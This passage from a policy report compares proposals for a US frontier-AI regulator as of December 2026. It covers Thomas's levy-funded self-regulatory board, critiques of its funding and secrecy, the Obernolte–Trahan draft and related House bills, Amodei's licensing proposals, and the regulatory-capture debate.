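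Under this division, officials whom the president can fire would decide on the heaviest sanctions. The board's strongest protection for the public would be its power to refuse approval, which would keep a model off the market unless someone reversed the refusal. An administration could still do so on appeal to help a favored company, but it would have to overrule the testers and, if anyone had standing to sue, defend its decision in court.

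Thomas would pay for all this with a levy on companies that provide computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. Congress would set a minimum and maximum rate. To illustrate with invented figures, if spending on AI computing were $400 billion a year and the levy were 0.1%, it would raise:

$400 billion × 0.001 = $400 million

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so an annual budget of about $400 million would pay for 400 engineers if the organization spent money on nothing else.

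A levy like this would make the organization less dependent on any single developer. The organization would still not be fully independent of the industry, because Google is both a frontier developer and a major seller of computing power, and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in AI developers. The Commerce Department, as supervisor, would be a bigger threat to the budget than any company, because it would have to approve the organization's spending. The SEC used that power to cut the accounting board's budget, and a minimum levy would not prevent the Commerce Department from doing the same.

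Thomas admits that Congress could give an ordinary agency high salaries, industry funding and faster procedures. He doubts that it would, because it has repeatedly given these advantages to self-regulatory organizations but never to a direct regulator.

### Funding, access and secrecy

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy accept that a body modeled on FINRA could work but think its design could easily go wrong. They published the article for the Council on Foreign Relations a week before Thomas's detailed proposal appeared. Two of them have been senior AI officials, at the National Security Agency and NIST.

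One proposal compares companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that pay for their own credit ratings. According to the proposal, a majority of public governors may not be enough, because those governors can acquire new conflicts of interest over time. It would therefore separate the work. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what counts as safe. Developers could pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would do the evaluations.

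Thomas's levy is compulsory and spread widely, so it avoids the worst feature of credit ratings. It would still fail their test, because money from AI companies would help pay the people who write the standards. Annual funding from Congress would remove that problem but expose the standard-setters to the yearly budget fights that Thomas wants to avoid. A one-time endowment from Congress would avoid both problems, although legislators rarely give up control of money this way.

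Thomas's plan does better on access. Nguyen and colleagues complain that evaluators currently see only what a company allows, under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time. They want companies to commit to several years of funding and access together, including access to internal models, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. Thomas would have Congress make membership and examinations compulsory. But his suggested first step is a voluntary body that the president could sponsor under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilization. That body would need the kind of agreement Nguyen and colleagues describe.

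Secrecy is the least developed part of Thomas's plan. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, FINRA's examiners have never produced a finding that was itself a national security secret, but an AI evaluator might discover a new way to attack a power grid. The evaluator's early access to every leading model would also make it an attractive target for spies. Thomas discusses security clearances but not who would decide which findings to classify.

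The president and his appointees control what the government classifies, so they could undo much of the board's independence by hiding a damaging result about a favored company. Nguyen and colleagues recommend agreeing on three levels of disclosure before the first secret finding: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. If the board always had to publish the rating, officials could protect the details of an attack without hiding that a model had failed.

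They also warn that nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of frontier models reliably. They would therefore certify a company's testing and monitoring processes rather than one version of a model, and say openly that early results are provisional. This would make a decision to halt a product easier to challenge, because provisional results are weaker evidence.

### The bills in Congress

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would turn CAISI into a regulator outside NIST and authorize $100 million a year for it. By Thomas's salary estimate, that amount would pay for at most 100 top engineers. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

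CAISI would license independent auditors and could set rules on their conflicts of interest and the quality of their work. Developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Bullock considers this the best federal framework so far, largely because the federal government can build expertise that states cannot. But he finds its enforcement unclear. Although CAISI could penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, the developer might not have to fix the problems the auditor found.

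For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI development. Bullock thinks the wording covers much more than the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and that Congress should not pass the draft as written. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

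In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill based on part of the draft, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Another House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

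John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, tried a different approach in a 2023 bill that never passed. Companies would have certified for themselves that their riskiest systems met Commerce Department standards. The department could have fined violators and, for intentional violations, banned them from deploying such systems.

### Anthropic's proposals

Amodei's June essay proposes AI oversight modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Government or licensed private testers would examine powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release.

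Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder, developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from seeking out a lenient one. Quartz (2026) reports that fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. For a developer the size of Google, these fines could be far larger than the few million dollars that state laws allow.

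*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines broader legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training as well as releases. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Stopping a training run could prevent harm from a model that a company uses only internally, but the regulator would have to predict the danger before the model was finished.

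The table compares the main options with CAISI as it is now.

| | Appointment | Tenure | Funding | Removal | Power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI now | Commerce Department | No fixed term | Federal budget | At will | None |
| Thomas's plan | Developers elect industry governors; both groups approve independents | Staggered, over four years | Levy on computing providers | Only by the board | Refuses approval; supervisor suspends released models |
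| Treasury plan | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Executive branch | A fixed term would not prevent removal | $100 million a year, if Congress votes it | Probably at will after *Slaughter* | No clear power |
| Amodei's June essay | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Government blocks or reverses releases; November outline adds training |

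In his essay, Amodei proposes giving the government the most power over models but does not explain how to protect the officials who would use it. That is a large gap, given that his company had two models pulled two days after the essay. Thomas explains in detail how to protect officials, but leaves the heaviest sanctions to officials who would not have that protection.

### Are the leading companies writing their own rules?

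Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published plans in June for regulating the models they sell. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. A rule that slows every company equally tends to preserve the leader's position. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

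Amodei complained in September that Anthropic had faced this accusation before for supporting regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that competition pushes companies to take more risks, so a careful company needs rules that bind its rivals too. Anthropic also asks for some measures that would cost it money, such as revenue-based fines and evaluators it could not choose. It wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless the federal rules are at least as strict.

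Those requests are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic only wants weak rules. But a company could still sincerely want strict rules that also suit it. Whatever a company's motives, keeping it out of decisions that determine who can compete with it is a useful safeguard.

Thomas recognizes this and has the supervisor, not the developers, decide which companies must join. The supervisor would also write the rules for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are often cheaper than the leading American ones, and many come from China. Thomas would let businesses deploy them only after the models passed safety tests. The tests are justified on safety grounds, but American developers would profit from every rival model that failed, so they should have no say in the results.

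Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the November plan a step in the right direction but wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while the United States seeks an international agreement. A domestic regulator could enforce a pause on American companies but would have no authority over Chinese ones.

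### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The administration has returned to voluntary commitments. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

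Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Clayton used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), so he knows how the agency supervises FINRA. The force has 120 days to report, until about the end of January 2027. But one of its purposes is to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

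Terry (2026) reported on December 1, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's November plan has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September but has not created a federal AI regulator. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with a Democratic Senate.
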